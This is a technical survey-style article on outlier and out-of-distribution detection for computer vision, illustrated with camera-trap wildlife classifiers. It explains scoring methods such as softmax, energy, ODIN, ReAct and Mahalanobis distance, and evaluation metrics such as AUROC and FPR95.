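# Outlier detection in training and deployment data for computer vision systems

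## What counts as an outlier and how a detector decides

Outlier detection in computer vision means finding images that do not fit the data a vision system is built on. The outlier may be a whole image, a region within one, or an image paired with a wrong label. Developers look for outliers in the training set before training a model, and among the new images the model receives once it is deployed. The task exists because an ordinary image classifier assigns every picture a label from a fixed list. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier that should reject a user's selfie instead of labeling it as a dish.

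### One system from data collection to use

Camera traps photograph whatever moves in front of them, and conservation groups use them to watch for rare animals and poachers. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (Fergus, 2026) describes Trap Tracker RT, a program that receives these pictures on a group's own computer and emails an alert when a chosen species appears. One model it can run, DeepFaune-SSA, uses a general-purpose detector to locate any animals, people and vehicles, then a classifier to label each animal as one of 33 kinds from sub-Saharan Africa. The classifier was trained on 52,292 images from several survey projects and African partners.

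A collection of this sort can contain several kinds of outlier:

- Corrupted images are damaged or unreadable, such as a frame that lost its lower half in transmission.
- Off-topic images show nothing the model should learn, such as grass moving in the wind. What counts as off-topic depends on the class list. Fergus, Stephens and colleagues (2026), in *Democratising Camera Trap AI*, gave their model of British wildlife a class for people, because surveys photograph them. The training set of the DeepFaune-SSA classifier leaves people out, because the detector in front of it already handles them.
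- Mislabelled images are sound pictures with the wrong name attached. Volunteers name many camera-trap images, and their accuracy varies with the species, the habitat and the camera set-up.
- Rare but valid images are correct and wanted, only unusual. The British data set has 274 labelled curlew chicks against 2,391 red foxes.
- Poisoned images come from someone who wants the trained model to fail. A poaching gang could, in principle, send a project rhinoceros pictures labelled as warthogs.

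It is often hard to tell which kind a suspicious picture belongs to. *Subtract the Corruption* (2025) applied a method for undoing label noise to the original training sets of MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes). It listed the first 64 images from each set whose predicted class moved away from the recorded label. Many looked mislabelled or ambiguous, but the rest were merely atypical, so deleting every listed image would also have removed good examples.

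After deployment, a camera may photograph an animal outside the 33 kinds, and none of the classifier's labels will be correct. *Improving Wildlife Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reviewed the best-known wildlife classifiers and concluded that none could detect animals from outside its training distribution. One of them, SpeciesNet, falls back on a genus or family name when its confidence is low, which makes errors less serious but does not mark the animal as unknown.

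Conditions also change. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026) examined 22 camera traps where performance dropped by more than 5%. At 16 of them the drop was under 10%, and the main cause was poor image quality, including blur, bad exposure and sensor noise. The study traced the larger drops at the other six to differences between training and test images, such as training on mostly daytime images and testing on mostly night-time ones. Some models handle change much better than others. DeepFaune-SSA identified the species correctly 90% of the time on 31,131 images from Kenya, Namibia and Malawi, none of which had contributed to its training data. Two simpler models trained on the same regional data were correct about 55% of the time.

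Finally, some outliers come from faults in the camera or the connection. An early version of Trap Tracker RT opened a picture one second into its 40-second upload, found no animal and raised no alert. The program now waits until the file has stopped growing for five seconds and, for JPEG files, until the end-of-image marker has arrived. These checks use no learned detector, and similarly simple ones should catch many corrupted images.

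### Why the two settings differ

A training set is fixed, so its owners can compare every image with every other, run computations that take days and ask people to review doubtful cases. They can also check each image against its recorded label. But they have no clean reference for what is normal, because the outliers are mixed in with the data that would define it. In practice, they treat whatever most of the images look like as normal.

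A deployed detector has the opposite advantages. Its developers can give it a reference set of normal images in advance, but each new picture arrives without a label and needs an answer quickly. In bench tests, Trap Tracker RT sent its alerts about six seconds after an upload finished. Statisticians make the same distinction. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) separates testing new points against clean data from the older problem of finding outliers within a single data set, which relies on modelling assumptions instead. The distinction is no longer perfectly sharp, because some recent detectors also learn from the test images they receive (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *Out-of-Distribution Detection*).

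### Semantic and covariate shift

Images from the same source as the training data are in-distribution (ID), and images from elsewhere are out-of-distribution (OOD). Covariate shift is one of two ways an image can be OOD. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) defines it as a change in P(X) while P(Y | X), the correct label for a given image, stays the same, where X is an image, Y is its label and P is probability. For example, a zebra photographed in fog should still be labeled "zebra". *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a paper on vision-based landing, lists weather, lighting and sensor characteristics as typical causes.

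Semantic shift is a change in the label distribution, P(Y). OOD researchers usually use the term more narrowly, for test images whose classes do not overlap with the trained classes. The literal definition would also include a change in class frequencies, such as a dry season with more elephants and fewer zebras.

Everyone treats a new class as OOD, but there is no consensus about covariate shift, as Yang, Zhou and Liu point out in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, counts a blurry dog as in-distribution because a good classifier should still answer "dog". *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) counts skin photographs with ink marks or colour charts as OOD, although the skin conditions are familiar. Fergus also calls the pictures from Kenya,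 Namibia and Malawi OOD, where the species are known but the places are new. The choice depends on how the model will be used. The survey by Yang and colleagues accepts that a medical imaging model may have to refuse anything that departs from its training data, whereas most classifiers should cope with fog. A detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which images the test counted as outliers.

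Researchers also grade outliers by difficulty, calling images near-OOD if they closely resemble the trained classes and far-OOD if they clearly do not. For a classifier of CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of animals and vehicles, OpenOOD v1.5 treats photographs of other specific objects as near and treats digits, textures and scenery as far. For ImageNet, with its thousand varied classes, Zhang and colleagues found no clear way to divide outliers by meaning, so they sorted the outlier sets by how badly existing detectors did on them and labeled the harder sets near.

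An outlier that looks more like normal data is not always harder to detect. Anthony and colleagues tested 40 detection methods, and most did better on outliers that looked like the part of the image the model relies on. With a classifier of reddish skin lesions, red ink was easier to detect than black ink, even though red ink looks more like a lesion.

### Five names for related tasks

Several research communities have worked on this problem under different names. Yang and colleagues put five of these lines of work into one framework, and *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2025) revisits that framework.

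| Task | What counts as normal | Change it looks for | Must it also classify normal images? | Status in Miyai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection, sensory | A predefined norm, such as an undamaged product | Covariate | No | Active |
| Anomaly detection, semantic | One class | Semantic | No | Inactive |
| Novelty detection | One trained class, or several taken together | Semantic | No | Inactive |
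| Open-set recognition | Several trained classes | Semantic | Yes | Absorbed into OOD detection |
| OOD detection | Usually several trained classes | Mainly semantic | Yes | Active |
| Outlier detection | The majority of the images in hand | Either | No | Inactive |

Novelty detection and semantic anomaly detection pose the same problem, but "anomaly" suggests an error or fraud, while "novelty" suggests something to learn from. Open-set recognition and OOD detection differed mostly in how researchers built their tests. An open-set test splits the classes of one data set, for example treating six digits as known and four as unknown, while an OOD test adds images from other data sets. Outlier detection differs from these four tasks because all the observations are available from the start, which makes it the natural way to frame cleaning a training set.

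The last column is based on a count by Miyai and colleagues of papers at leading venues from 2021 to April 2025. They counted only papers that used vision-language models such as CLIP, which learn to match images with text, so the count leaves out work on dataset cleaning that uses other tools. They attribute the low activity in outlier detection to how little data CLIP needs for a new task.

CLIP also required a new definition of OOD, because its training data are so broad that "outside the training distribution" is not a very useful description. For models like CLIP, an image is OOD if it belongs to none of the classes the user has named. If a ranger enters only "lion" and "leopard", an image of a zebra is OOD, even if CLIP was trained on many images of zebras.

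### Features, logits and softmax

Most detectors work on numbers that a neural network computes on its way to an answer. The network passes the image through a series of layers and arrives at a long list of numbers, the features or embedding. Images that the network treats as similar tend to get similar lists. The final layer turns the features into one raw score per class, and these scores are the logits. Softmax then converts the logits into probabilities. If zₖ is the logit for class k, its probability is

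pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the classes.

Suppose a classifier for elephant, zebra and hyena produces logits of 2, 1 and 0, which give probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. If the elephant logit rises from 2 to 4, its probability rises to 94%, because the exponential function grows quickly. The three probabilities always sum to one, even when the picture shows a pangolin, so the classifier cannot output "none of these".

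Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average top probability of 91%. That figure is worthless as a measure of certainty. But across their tests, outliers tended to receive lower top probabilities than normal images did, which is enough to rank images by how unusual they are.

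### The score and the threshold

Detectors differ in how they compute a score, but nearly all of them end in the same rule. Let S(x) be the outlier score of image x, with higher values for more unusual images, and let λ be a threshold:

- if S(x) ≥ λ, flag x as an outlier;
- if S(x) < λ, accept x as normal.

A simple score is one minus the top softmax probability, which gives the elephant pictures above scores of 0.33 and 0.06. Some papers give normal images the higher scores, which reverses the signs and inequalities. The rule can wrongly flag a normal image, which is a false alarm, or wrongly accept an outlier. Lowering the threshold λ catches more outliers but causes more false alarms, and choosing λ is a separate problem.

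### Measuring a detector: AUROC and FPR95

Suppose a camera-trap detector has scored ten pictures. The scores here are invented.

| Picture | Truth | Outlier score |
|---|---|---|
| Zebra, daylight | Normal | 0.05 |
| Elephant, daylight | Normal | 0.10 |
| Impala, daylight | Normal | 0.15 |
| Giraffe, dusk | Normal | 0.20 |
| Goat, not a trained class | Outlier | 0.25 |
| Hyena, night | Normal | 0.30 |
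| Pangolin, not a trained class | Outlier | 0.55 |
| Lion, badly blurred | Normal | 0.60 |
| Rucksack against the lens | Outlier | 0.80 |
| Grey frame from a failed upload | Outlier | 0.90 |

AUROC is the chance that a random outlier scores higher than a random normal image, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Four outliers and six normal images make 24 pairs. The goat scores higher than four of the normal images, the pangolin higher than five, and the rucksack and the grey frame higher than all six. That puts 21 pairs in the right order, for an AUROC of 21/24, or 0.875. The name stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", which plots the share of outliers caught against the share of normal images wrongly flagged at each threshold.

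FPR95 is the share of outliers a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of normal images. Lower is better. With only six normal images, accepting five gives 83%, so the threshold has to accept all six and must lie just above the blurred lion's score. The goat and the pangolin are then accepted too, and FPR95 is 50%. If the lion had scored 0.35, FPR95 would have been 25%, while AUROC would have risen only to 0.92. On real test sets no single image affects FPR95 this much, but the metric still depends heavily on the most unusual few per cent of the normal images.

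AUROC does not depend on how rare outliers are. At a threshold of 0.5, the toy detector catches three of the four outliers and flags one normal image in six. At the same rates, a season with 6,000 normal images and four outliers would produce 1,000 false alarms and three correct detections, and the AUROC would still be 0.875.

The term "false positive" causes more confusion than either measure. In statistics, a false positive is a normal point that a test has flagged, and Bates and colleagues use the term that way. Many benchmark papers call normal images the positive class, so their false positive is an outlier that the detector accepted. FPR95 as defined above follows this usage, which *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features* (2022) spells out. But in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund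 (2023) found that some benchmark papers treat normal images as positive, others treat outliers as positive, and some don't specify. The survey by Yang and colleagues uses the opposite convention from OpenOOD v1.5, although the two papers have three authors in common.

AUROC is the same under either convention, but FPR95 is not. If outliers are the positive class, the threshold must be low enough for the detector to flag 95% of them. In the toy set that means all four, so the threshold drops to the goat's score of 0.25, and the detector also flags two of the six normal images, the hyena and the lion. FPR95 for the same ten scores is then 33% instead of 50%.

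## Scores from a classifier's outputs

The outlier scores that require the least computation reuse numbers that a classifier already computes when it labels an image. These detectors are post-hoc, meaning they use a trained model without changing its weights. Some use only the softmax probabilities, some use the logits, and some alter the features from which the network computes the logits. As before, a higher score means a more unusual image.

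### Maximum softmax probability

The oldest of these scores is one minus the classifier's top probability:

S(x) = 1 − maxₖ pₖ

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the classifier's top probability as a baseline outlier score in 2016. The score can rank images well even when the probabilities are far too high. When they showed typeface letters to a classifier of handwritten digits, the average top probability was 92%, yet the AUROC was still 0.85. With photographs of scenery as the outliers, the AUROC was 0.95 for a CIFAR-10 classifier and 0.91 for a CIFAR-100 classifier. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described the score as a baseline that was hard to beat.

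Hendrycks and Gimpel also used the score to detect a classifier's mistakes on normal images, with an AUROC of 0.93 on CIFAR-10. This overlap is a drawback for outlier detection, because a low top probability may come from either an unfamiliar object or a difficult picture of a familiar one.

### What softmax discards

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding five to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The table below shows this for three pictures, with invented logits for elephant, leopard and cheetah.

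| Picture | Logits | Maximum softmax probability | Maximum logit | Energy | ODIN, temperature step only | GEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elephant | 8, 5, 5 | 0.09 | −8 | −8.1 | 0.6660 | 2.24 |
| Rucksack (outlier) | 3, 0, 0 | 0.09 | −3 | −3.1 | 0.6660 | 2.24 |
| Half-hidden leopard | 1, 10, 9 | 0.27 | −10 | −10.3 | 0.6656 | 2.09 |

The pictures of the elephant and the rucksack both get a top probability of 0.91, so both have an outlier score of 0.09, even though every logit is five points higher for the elephant. The leopard picture has the highest logit of the three, but its probability is split between the leopard and cheetah classes, so this score ranks it as more unusual than the rucksack.

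*Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) proposed the maximum logit score, S(x) = −maxₖ zₖ, which uses the classifier's largest logit instead of its top probability. The score was intended for classifiers with hundreds of classes, many of which look alike. Such a classifier often gives a familiar image a low top probability only because the image's exact class is hard to determine. With CIFAR-10's ten distinct classes, the two scores had nearly equal AUROCs, 0.901 and 0.902. The maximum logit raised the average AUROC from 0.85 to 0.87 with ImageNet, and from 0.76 to 0.86 with Places365, a collection of scenes in 365 categories. Much of the Places365 gain came from artificial images of blobs. On real scenes from categories outside Places365, AUROC rose only from 0.61 to 0.64.

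The maximum logit also suits classifiers that give one image several labels, such as "person" and "dog". These models compute a separate probability for each label, so they have no softmax output to take the maximum of. When Hendrycks and colleagues applied a softmax to one of these models, AUROC fell by about 20%.

### Energy

The energy score replaces the largest logit with a soft version of the maximum that takes in every class:

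E(x) = −log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

For the elephant this is −log(e⁸ + e⁵ + e⁵), or about −8.1, and for the rucksack it is about −3.1. The name comes from physics, where free energy has the same form. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, showed how energy and softmax are related:

log maxₖ pₖ = E(x) + maxₖ zₖ

Normal images tend to have a lower energy and a higher top logit, so adding the two terms cancels part of the signal. In one of the paper's examples, a CIFAR-10 classifier gave a top probability of 1.0 to a normal image and 0.99 to a photograph of a house number. Their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

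Energy needs no tuning. Its formula can include a temperature that divides the logits, but raising the temperature above 1 made detection worse. Averaged across six sets of outliers, using energy instead of the maximum softmax probability reduced the CIFAR-10 classifier's FPR95 from 51% to 33% and raised AUROC from 0.91 to 0.92. On images of textures, however, AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.85. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a more recent test on pictures of plant diseases, also reports that energy outperformed the maximum softmax probability without retraining.

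Liu, Owens and colleagues argue that training makes energy low for normal images, because each training step raises the logit of the correct class and lowers the others, and the largest logit dominates the energy. They also describe energy as aligned with the density of the data, meaning that it is low where training images are common. An ordinary classifier's training does not guarantee this, because the loss depends only on the probabilities. For an elephant, the logits (8, 5, 5) and (3, 0, 0) incur the same loss despite their different energies. The overall level of the logits is a by-product of training, and it may or may not reflect how familiar an image is.

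The softmax discards the overall level of the logits, which can help as well as hurt detection. *GEN* (Liu, Lochman and Zach, 2023) compares the energy score with the maximum softmax probability on several ImageNet classifiers. On a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, energy had an average AUROC of 0.95 and the maximum softmax probability 0.89. On ResNet-50-D, a convolutional network, energy had 0.71 and the maximum softmax probability 0.78. A developer would have to test both scores on their own model to know which to use.

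### ODIN: temperature and a nudge to the image

ODIN, from Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, keeps the top probability as its score but changes how the network arrives at it. The first change is to divide every logit by a temperature T before applying softmax:

pₖ(x; T) = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

At T = 1,000 the probabilities are nearly equal, but their small differences are still useful. The top probability then depends almost entirely on the average gap between the top logit and the rest. At T = 1, uneven gaps also lower it, which penalises normal images. A picture of a dog, for example, often gets a high logit for "cat" and a very low one for "truck", while an outlier's logits below the top one tend to be close together. In the table, the leopard's top logit is on average five points above the others,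 compared with three for the rucksack, and the temperature step ranks these two correctly. It cannot separate the elephant from the rucksack, because adding the same amount to every logit still leaves the probabilities unchanged.

The second change alters the image itself. ODIN finds the direction in which each pixel would have to move to raise the top probability, then moves every pixel by the same tiny amount ε in that direction:

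x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log maxₖ pₖ(x; T))

The gradient ∇ₓ measures how strongly the result responds to each pixel. The score is 1 − maxₖ pₖ(x′; T). ODIN relies on the observation that the probabilities respond more strongly for normal images than for outliers, so the nudge widens the gap between their scores. The system still takes its class label from the original image. An attacker can reverse the same calculation to lower the probability of the correct class and fool the classifier.

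In one test, ODIN cut FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3% for a CIFAR-10 classifier, with crops from a reduced version of ImageNet as outliers. It helped far less when the outliers resembled the training data. When Liang and colleagues trained a classifier on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and used the other 20 as outliers, ODIN cut FPR95 only from 84.1% to 81.1%.

The tuning method also made ODIN look better than it would in practice. For each outlier set, Liang and colleagues held out 1,000 of its images and used them to choose among ten temperatures and 21 values of ε. Users rarely have a sample of the outliers they will encounter. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) pointed out that this procedure produces a different ε for every outlier set, and introduced a way to choose ε without outliers. Liang and colleagues reported, however, that the choice of outliers for tuning seemed unimportant.

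### GEN: more information from the probabilities

GEN is short for "generalized entropy". It uses only the probabilities, as the 2016 baseline does, but it considers many classes instead of one:

G(x) = Σₘ pₘ^γ (1 − pₘ)^γ

The sum runs over the M largest probabilities, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. Training pushes a classifier towards giving one class a probability of 1 and all the others 0, in which case every term is zero. GEN measures how far the output departs from that ideal, and a small γ magnifies slight departures. With γ = 0.1, a class with a probability of 0.1% adds 0.50 to the score, and no class can add more than 0.87. The leopard in the table scores lower than the rucksack because its uncertainty is limited to two classes.

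This sensitivity is a problem when there are a thousand classes, because random variation among hundreds of tiny probabilities can outweigh everything else. Liu, Lochman and Zach therefore counted only the 100 most likely ImageNet classes. Averaged over four classifiers, GEN's AUROC was 0.86, compared with 0.81 for the maximum softmax probability and 0.79 for energy. They had tried different values of γ and M on the test data, which tends to inflate results, but GEN still led on two further collections of outliers. GEN gives the elephant and the rucksack the same score because their probabilities are identical.

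### Changing the features before scoring

The next group of methods alters the features and then computes an ordinary score, usually energy. A classifier's final layer computes each class's logit as a weighted sum of the features, so a few extreme features can produce a high logit on their own.

ReAct clips those extremes. Its premise is that outliers sometimes trigger abnormally high activations (feature values), which make the network overconfident. As *ReAct* (2021) describes it, the method has three steps:

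1. Collect the activations for a set of normal images and take a high percentile of them as a ceiling c. With the 90th percentile, nine in ten normal activations lie below c.
2. For each new image, replace every feature hᵢ with min(hᵢ, c).
3. Recompute the logits from the clipped features, then the energy.

Suppose a class's logit is the sum of three features. An outlier with features 0.5, 0.7 and 6.0 gets a logit of 7.2, while a normal image with features 0.9, 0.8 and 1.1 gets 2.8. Capping each feature at 1 lowers the outlier's logit to 2.2 and the normal image's to 2.7, so the normal image now has the higher logit.

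ReAct's ceiling on activations has to reflect what is normal for the model. Liu, Lochman and Zach also tried setting it from only the test image's activations, which requires no other data. On one large convolutional network, this barely changed the energy score's AUROC of 0.77, whereas standard ReAct raised it to 0.84. But on another network, RepVGG, standard ReAct lowered the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.65.

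ASH, short for "activation shaping", works on the opposite end of the range. *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) sets a large share of an image's activations to zero, starting with the smallest, and makes a light adjustment to the rest. The idea is that most activations contribute little to recognising the object, so removing them should reduce noise. In one version, the adjustment multiplies the surviving activations by exp(r), where

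r = (sum of all activations) / (sum of the surviving activations)

Suppose a normal image has activations of 3, 3, 2 and 2, and an outlier has 9, 1, 0 and 0. If ASH keeps the top half, r is 10/6 for the normal image and 10/10 for the outlier. The multipliers are then about 5.3 and 2.7. An image whose activity is spread over many features thus gets a larger boost than one whose activity is concentrated in a few. The boost raises its logits and lowers its energy.

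SCALE uses the same kind of multiplier but sets nothing to zero. *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement* (2023) analysed how activations differ between normal images and outliers, and concluded that ASH succeeded because of its rescaling and that its pruning did harm. Multiplying every feature by the same number rarely changes which class comes first, so SCALE preserves the classifier's accuracy. Because the final layer only adds up weighted features, scaling them is nearly the same as scaling the logits. *Logit Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Djurisic, Liu and Nikolic, 2024) scales the logits directly.

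All three methods depend on patterns in the activations that may not appear when a model is trained differently. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) found that ReAct and SCALE in particular performed worse on models trained with newer recipes.

### Catalyst

A recent addition uses information that the network discards when it computes its features. The last convolutional layer of a typical network produces a small grid of numbers for each channel, and each channel responds to one kind of visual pattern. The network then averages each grid into a single feature. A weak response across the whole grid can therefore produce the same average as a strong response in a single spot.

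Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *Catalyst*, go back to the grids. For each channel i they compute one statistic sᵢ, which is the mean, the standard deviation or the maximum. They clip it at a ceiling c, as ReAct does, and add up the results to get a factor F that multiplies the existing score:

F(x) = Σᵢ min(sᵢ(x), c)

S(x) = F(x) · E(x)

Energies are usually negative, so multiplying by a larger factor F makes an image look more normal. Among the other statistics tried, the median made detection worse, and entropy helped on only some networks. Adding F to the energy instead of multiplying could work equally well, but only if the ceiling was chosen very carefully.

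Catalyst performed best in combination with ReAct. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, the pair had an average FPR95 of 17.0%, compared with 21.9% for SCALE, the best earlier method in the comparison. The reported relative reduction is 22.25%, or about five percentage points. Without ReAct, Catalyst reached between 28% and 30%, much better than plain energy at 57% but worse than SCALE. The relative gain for the pair was 33% on CIFAR-10 and 28% on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, but only about 6% on ImageNet with MobileNet-v2, a compact network.

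Most of these outliers were easy to detect. Catalyst did only marginally better than SCALE when a CIFAR-10 classifier had to reject CIFAR-100 images, which also show everyday objects. Hassan and colleagues tested Catalyst only on convolutional networks and leave transformers to future work. They chose their own outlier sets over the OpenOOD benchmark, partly because OpenOOD tunes detectors on a sample of outliers. They tuned the ceiling on normal images with added noise, which is closer to what a user could do in practice.

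### What each method needs

Zhang and colleagues found that no detector performed best on every data set, so the choice of detector often depends on what a system gives access to and how much time it has.

| Method | What it reads | What the user must choose | Extra work per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | Probabilities | Nothing | Negligible |
| Maximum logit | Logits | Nothing | Negligible |
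| Energy | Logits | Nothing | Negligible |
| ODIN | Logits and gradients | T and ε | A backward pass and a second forward pass |
| GEN | Probabilities | γ and M | Negligible |
| ReAct | Features | Ceiling, from normal images | Clipping, then the final layer again |
| ASH | Features | Share to prune | Pruning and rescaling, then the final layer again |
| SCALE | Features | Percentile for the multiplier | Rescaling, then the final layer again |
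| Catalyst | Grids before averaging | Statistic, and ceiling from normal images | Under 0.01% of a ResNet-50's computation |

ODIN roughly triples the computation for each image, and it needs gradients, which software for running models on small devices often cannot compute. The other methods in the table add so little computation that a camera trap's computer could run several of them together.

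Limited access to a classifier can restrict the choice of score more than speed does. Many commercial classifiers run on the supplier's servers and return only probabilities. A customer can take the logarithms of these to recover the differences between the logits, but not their overall level. The customer therefore can't use energy, the maximum logit or any method that needs features, but can still use the maximum softmax probability, GEN and ODIN's temperature step.

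## Scores from distance and density

A classifier's final layer may turn a thousand features into three logits, so two images with very different features can produce the same outputs. Distance-based detectors avoid this loss of information by comparing an image's features with those of the training images. Density-based detectors estimate how probable an image is under a statistical model of the training data. The two approaches overlap, because an image that is far from all the training images usually has low probability under such a model.

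### The Mahalanobis detector

An ordinary distance treats every feature alike, but some features vary widely among normal images and others hardly at all. The Mahalanobis distance divides out this normal variation. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, describe the detector in steps:

1. Average the features of the training images in each class k to get the class mean μₖ.
2. Subtract from each training image's features the mean of its own class, then compute one covariance matrix C from all the results. The matrix records how much each feature varies and which features vary together.
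3. For a new image with features h, compute the squared distance to every class mean: dₖ(h) = (h − μₖ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h − μₖ).
4. Use the smallest of these as the outlier score: S(x) = minₖ dₖ(h).

Suppose there are two features, which vary independently with variances of 4 and 0.25, and a class has its mean at (0, 0). The Euclidean distance from the mean is 4 for the point (4, 0) and 2 for the point (0, 2). The detector divides each squared difference by the feature's variance, which gives 16/4 = 4 for the first point and 4/0.25 = 16 for the second. Taking square roots gives distances of 2 and 4, so the second point is more unusual even though its Euclidean distance is smaller. If a second class had the same variances and its mean at (0, 2.5), the point (0, 2) would be at a distance of only 1 from that class, and the detector would probably accept it.

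The matrix also accounts for correlations between features. If two features normally rise and fall together, an image with one high and the other low gets a large distance, even if each value is common on its own.

The method assumes that each class forms a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape, described by a single covariance matrix. One reason for sharing the matrix is that, with 1,024 features, it has more than 500,000 distinct entries, far too many to estimate from the 1,300 or so images in a typical ImageNet class.

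### Relative Mahalanobis and Mahalanobis++

An image can be far from every class for reasons that have nothing to do with its class, such as odd lighting. Relative Mahalanobis, proposed in 2021 for near-OOD images, fits one more Gaussian to all the training images together and subtracts the distance to it:

S(x) = minₖ dₖ(h) − d₀(h)

Here d₀ is the squared distance under that overall Gaussian. Suppose a badly lit zebra has squared distances of 30 from its class and 27 from the overall mean, while an unfamiliar antelope has 25 and 12. The plain detector ranks the zebra as more unusual, but the relative scores are 3 for the zebra and 13 for the antelope, so the relative detector ranks the antelope as more unusual.

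Müller and Hein's Mahalanobis++ addresses the plain detector's inconsistency across ImageNet classifiers. The plain detector did very well with some classifiers and badly with others that were just as accurate. On NINCO, a hand-checked set of images from outside ImageNet's classes, it had an FPR95 of 31% with one vision transformer but 58% with SwinV2-B, a more accurate classifier.

They traced the difference to the length of the feature list, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared values. If the features were Gaussian, nearly all images in a class would have features of almost the same length. SwinV2-B's feature lengths varied far more, both within and between classes. Images with longer features got higher outlier scores, whether or not they were outliers. Plain black or single-colour images tend to produce short features, which explains why the detector often accepted them as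 normal.

The remedy is to divide each feature list by its length before doing anything else:

ĥ = h / ‖h‖

The lists (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.6, 0.8), so only their direction affects the distances. The developer then computes the means, the matrix and the distances as before. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) notes that the method has no settings to tune.

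Scaling the features cut FPR95 on NINCO from 58% to 31% with SwinV2-B. Across 44 ImageNet classifiers, it lowered average FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9%. It made results worse for three of the classifiers, two of which were transformers whose feature lengths were already close to what a Gaussian would give. Müller and Hein also tested 17 kinds of simple synthetic image. With a transformer pretrained with CLIP, plain Mahalanobis accepted more than a tenth of the images for 14 of the 17 kinds, while Mahalanobis++ did so for none.

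### Nearest neighbours and older tools

The k-nearest-neighbour detector makes no assumption about the shape of a class. It stores the features of the training images, usually scaled to unit length, and uses the distance from the new image to its k-th closest match:

S(x) = ‖ĥ − ĥ₍ₖ₎‖

In this formula, k is the number of neighbours, not a class. With k = 1, a single stray pangolin image in the training set would make every similar pangolin image look normal. A larger k guards against this, but k should stay below the size of the smallest class. Otherwise, even a typical image of that class would be compared with images of other classes.

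The main drawback of nearest neighbours is storage. The features of 1.3 million ImageNet images, at 1,024 numbers each, take up about 5 gigabytes, while the means and matrix for Mahalanobis need about 8 megabytes. In Müller and Hein's comparison, nearest neighbours had an average FPR95 of 48.9%, much worse than Mahalanobis++. The method did better on a smaller problem. In *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) compared nine detectors on a CIFAR-10 classifier, and nearest neighbours had the best average rank.

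Two older tools for general data analysis can run on the same features. Local outlier factor divides the density of training images around a new image's neighbours by the density around the image itself. A ratio near 1 is normal, and a much higher one means that the image is unusually isolated compared with its neighbours. This helps when some classes are naturally more spread out than others. Isolation forest repeatedly picks a feature at random and splits the data at a random value. An outlier tends to end up alone after far fewer splits than an image in a dense group. Neither tool needs class labels, so both can also search a training set for outliers.

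### ViM

ViM, short for "virtual-logit matching", combines the features with the logits. It first finds the directions in which the training features vary most. The part of a new image's features that lies outside these directions is the residual r, which is usually small for normal images. ViM turns the size of the residual into an extra logit, v = α‖r‖, and chooses α so that on the training images v is on average as large as the top logit. The outlier score is the softmax probability of this invented class:

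S(x) = exp(v) / (exp(v) + Σₖ exp(zₖ))

This ranks images in the same order as v + E(x), where E is the energy score, so an image ranks as unusual if it has a large residual, weak logits or both.

If images of an elephant and a pangolin both produce the logits 8, 5 and 5, no score that uses only the logits can separate them. If the virtual logit v is 7 for the elephant and 11 for the pangolin, their ViM scores are 0.25 and 0.95. ViM averaged an FPR95 of 41.9% over the 44 classifiers, the best of the detectors not derived from Mahalanobis.

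### Features from a foundation model

Training a classifier does not reward it for learning details that don't help separate its own classes, and a better distance formula cannot restore information that the features lack. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The features of the dogs largely overlapped with those of the cats, and the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 0.54, barely better than guessing.

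Developers can instead take the features from a foundation model such as DINOv2 or DINOv3. These models learn from very large collections of unlabelled images, so their features are not specialised to a fixed list of classes. The developer keeps the model frozen, runs the normal images through it once, and applies nearest neighbours or Mahalanobis distance to the resulting features.

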